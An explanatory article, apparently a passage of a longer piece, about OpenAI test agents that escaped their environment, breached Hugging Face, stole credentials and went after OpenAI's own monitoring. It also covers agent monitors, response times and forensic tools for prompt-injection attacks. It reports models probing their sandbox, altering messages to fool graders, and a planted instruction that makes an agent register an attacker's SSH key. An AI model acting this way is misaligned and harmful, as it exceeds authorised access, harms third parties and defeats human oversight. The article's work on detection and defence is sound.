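| 27 June | Scanned the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
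| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package server, which they already controlled | An alert led responders to the intrusion. They took the server offline and rebuilt it |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet again, after cyber tests had resumed on 7 July | OpenAI lists no alert |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server | Hugging Face detected the intrusion at some point in the following days |
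| 16 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | – | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Used stolen identities inside OpenAI's own network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | – | The two companies compared evidence and connected the incidents |

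Eleven and a half days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. OpenAI had received a correct alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and the responders had found the agents' message board, so a lack of signals doesn't fully explain the delay. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board, or understand its significance, when they dealt with the server failure in July.

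OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff let the run continue. They might expect a test of hacking skill to include a network scan, so knowing that a test was under way may have led them to mistake a real warning for authorised work. Snowflake's detector uses the same kind of context to dismiss alerts about its security testers. This is safe only if the context specifies which systems a test may touch, not just that a test is under way.

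In the response on 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring sensors. They later gained control of the machine running their container and created a new administrator account. The length of an exposure therefore depends on response time as well as detection time, and a slow response can give an intruder the means to attack the monitor.

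It is less clear how quickly Hugging Face detected the breach, because two accounts point to different dates. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on a Thursday and says the company detected the breach "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. The last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered was on 13 July, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

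Accounts also differ on smaller details. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July instead of 17 July. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the June alert and the response on 19 July, so the public account of those decisions comes mainly from OpenAI.

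### How OpenAI monitors its agents

Before the breach, OpenAI already had a monitor that might have detected the problem sooner, but had focused it on the coding agents its own staff use, and less on research runs such as ExploitGym. The monitor reads a model's chain of thought (the text in which the model reasons before it acts), together with its tool calls and the order of events, and looks for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around security controls.

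OpenAI has since extended it to training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't show within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On that schedule, an alert at 12:03 on 19 July would have led to a pause by about 13:03, well before the agents read the 956 secrets.

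The second half of that rule matters because in June, staff let a run continue when they only partly understood the agents' behaviour. They now have to rule out a problem before letting a run continue.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on records of the incident, a separate reviewer model, which checks risky tool calls before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI got both results after it knew what to look for. OpenAI's account of the monitoring doesn't include the number of alerts or false alarms, even for the coding agents it has monitored longest, so outsiders can't calculate precision as they can for Snowflake.

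Reviews of millions of past runs turned up earlier signs. OpenAI found that the main model in the breach probed its surroundings more and more often during part of one of its training runs. In other cases, models tried to erase or alter their messages to fool an automated grader. OpenAI also saw attempts to manipulate tool records, but none of these changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

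The models described these deceptions openly in their chains of thought, which makes them easier to catch. A hijacked agent may be harder to catch. If the model treats a planted instruction as part of the user's request, its reasoning may not mention cheating or evasion, only a plan to carry out what looks like the task.

### A confirmed hijack and the signal that revealed it

Many well-known attacks on agents are demonstrations. Magallon cites EchoLeak, a flaw disclosed by the firm Aim Security, in which a crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data. He also cites a test by General Analysis, in which text in a support ticket made a coding agent leak access tokens. Such work proves that an attack is possible, but not which signal would alert a company to one during normal operations.

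The Hugging Face breach included a confirmed code hijack, although the target was a data-processing service, not an AI agent. The service's workers read datasets that users upload and return some of the rows. A malicious dataset made workers run the attacker's code, and OpenAI counts 41 affected workers. From there, the agents collected credentials and moved into other systems.

Hugging Face says it discovered the compromise by correlating several signals. Its software looks for anomalies in security records, and a language model sorts the results to separate likely attacks from daily noise. Hugging Face doesn't identify the signals, so it's unclear whether a new process, an unfamiliar connection or a use of stolen credentials contributed most.

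Security vendors quickly drew their own lessons from the attack. Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* argues that the anomalies were only noise until Hugging Face correlated them. Elastic says its existing rules cover several stages of the attack, but it matched them after the details were public, which is much easier than picking out the same events among a customer's normal alerts.

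The order of events also limits what a process monitor could have done. At 04:38 on 11 July, a worker returned secrets from its own settings in an otherwise normal reply, without running any command for the attacker. The first confirmed command on a worker came at 16:07. A monitor that waited for a new shell would have been at least eleven hours late, even on a service with a narrow, repetitive job. Checking replies for credentials might have exposed the first theft.

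### Reconstructing an attack after an alert

After Hugging Face learned of the intrusion, it used language-model agents to work out what the attacker had done. From a log of more than 17,000 events, the agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused the job because the log was full of attack commands, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

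A later timeline from Hugging Face covers about 17,600 actions, which the company recovered from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. Such a log can reveal far more than the victim's own records, but that evidence is lost if the attacker deletes it. The log also wasn't enough to identify the culprit. OpenAI did that on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

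After a prompt injection, an investigator also has to find the planted text. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, start from one suspicious tool call and work backwards. In their example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a GitHub repository. The release page contains a hidden instruction. The agent finishes the user's task, but along the way it also registers an attacker's SSH key, reads emails, verifies an account and clears its working memory. Suppose an auditor notices only the last of these steps. AgentTracer then does the following:

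1. It finds the closest earlier user request and keeps the part of the log between that request and the suspicious call.
2. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to link each tool call to the information that prompted it. Clearing the memory and registering the key share no data, so a graph of data flows alone wouldn't connect them.
3. It compares every call with what the request allows, checking the action, its target and any conditions.
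4. It follows the unauthorised calls back to the outside content that started them, here the release page.

The auditor knows from the result to revoke the key as well as distrust the page. Without the full chain, someone might restore the memory but leave the attacker with access to the repository.

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on logs of successful attacks from two benchmarks, mixed with 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 normal tool calls. It found the call that brought in the planted text in 94.17% of cases, and 93.56% of the steps in its reconstructed chains were correct. Both figures apply only when someone has already identified a call that belongs to an attack. At Snowflake, 92% of alerts were about authorised work, so an investigator would also need to know how often AgentTracer builds a convincing attack chain from a harmless call.

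Many applications leave less to the model because their code fixes the order of the steps. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) presents Origin, a tool for these applications that looks for the function call that first let the malicious content in. In one case, the program GPT-Researcher wrote a report with false information about Nvidia's share price. From the log, the analyst could rule out both a model error and tampered web pages, so the remaining explanation was a poisoned document in the knowledge base. But the log didn't record individual function calls, and even after the analyst had used it to discard irrelevant code, 1,518 calls could have been responsible.

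Origin groups the program's variables by the kind of source their data comes from, such as the web or stored documents. The analyst can then search for calls that retrieve stored documents and affect the final report, which narrows the results to the call that loaded the file. If the program logged that call's arguments, the user can see which document to delete. Otherwise, the developers know where to add logging for future attacks.

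The tool found the right call in all eight incidents tested, across five applications. With so few incidents, its true success rate could be as low as about 70%. Cai and colleagues exclude agents like OpenClaw, in which the model chooses each step as it runs, because the program's code doesn't determine what happens next.

AgentTracer handles that kind of agent, but it needs a log of the agent's reasoning that the attacker can't alter. It also assumes the attack began after the latest user request. If a planted note has been in the agent's memory file for a week, the search would probably end when the agent reread the note. The investigator would then have to find the session that wrote it and start again from there, provided the company still has that session's log.
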